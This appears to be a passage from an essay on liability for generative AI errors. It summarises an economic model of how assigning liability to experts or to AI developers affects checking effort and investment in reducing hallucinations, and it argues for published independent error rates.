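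The developer's defence is the weakest part of the proposal. Following a framework proves that a company took certain steps, but Richards, Layton & Finger had a policy and training too. A better test would also require measured results, such as the share of wrong outputs that typical users caught before the product went on sale.

### How liability changes the effort to prevent errors

Liability also affects how hard the expert and the AI developer each try to avoid mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this with an economic model of the two.

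The expert, who might be a surgeon, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more but harms someone else if conditions are bad. Before choosing, the expert can buy a recommendation from an AI. The recommendation is correct unless the AI hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert cannot see how much the developer has invested.

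In one of the paper's examples, the risky option has a value of 4 and a 30% chance of bad conditions. If conditions are bad, the victim loses 20 and the expert loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

Under the paper's formulas, an expert who is liable takes the safe option if the AI is reliable less than 14% of the time, checks favourable recommendations if it is reliable 14% to 89% of the time, and follows them unchecked above that. These choices are the most efficient for society. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it pays no damages and customers cannot see the improvement.

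If the developer is liable, the expert in this example follows every favourable recommendation without checking. The developer has a reason to improve its product, since each extra percentage point of reliability reduces its expected damages by 0.03. If the expert were checking, the reduction would be only 0.006, because the checks would prevent most of the harm. Better reviewers can therefore lead to less reliable software by weakening the developer's incentive to improve it.

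De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better only while the AI is good enough to be worth using but unreliable enough to need checking. Once the AI is very reliable, they conclude, the developer should be liable instead.

They also consider a compromise in which the expert is liable if they did not check, and the developer is liable if the expert did. Rule 11 resembles the part of this compromise that covers experts, because a lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry does not violate it. The compromise encourages checking but can lead to too much of it, since experts may check only to shift liability to the developer. The radiologist's second look in the mock-jury study could become a check done only for that purpose.

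In the model, a check works equally well however good the AI is. If real reviewers become less vigilant as errors become rarer, the argument for eventually making developers liable is stronger.

Much of the conflict in the model arises because customers cannot see how accurate the AI is. If they could, they would pay more for a more accurate one, so the developer would invest the right amount even if the expert were liable, and the expert would still check whenever it was worthwhile. Regulators could move towards that result by requiring vendors to publish error rates from independent tests. A radiologist accused of ignoring an alert could also show those rates to the jury.
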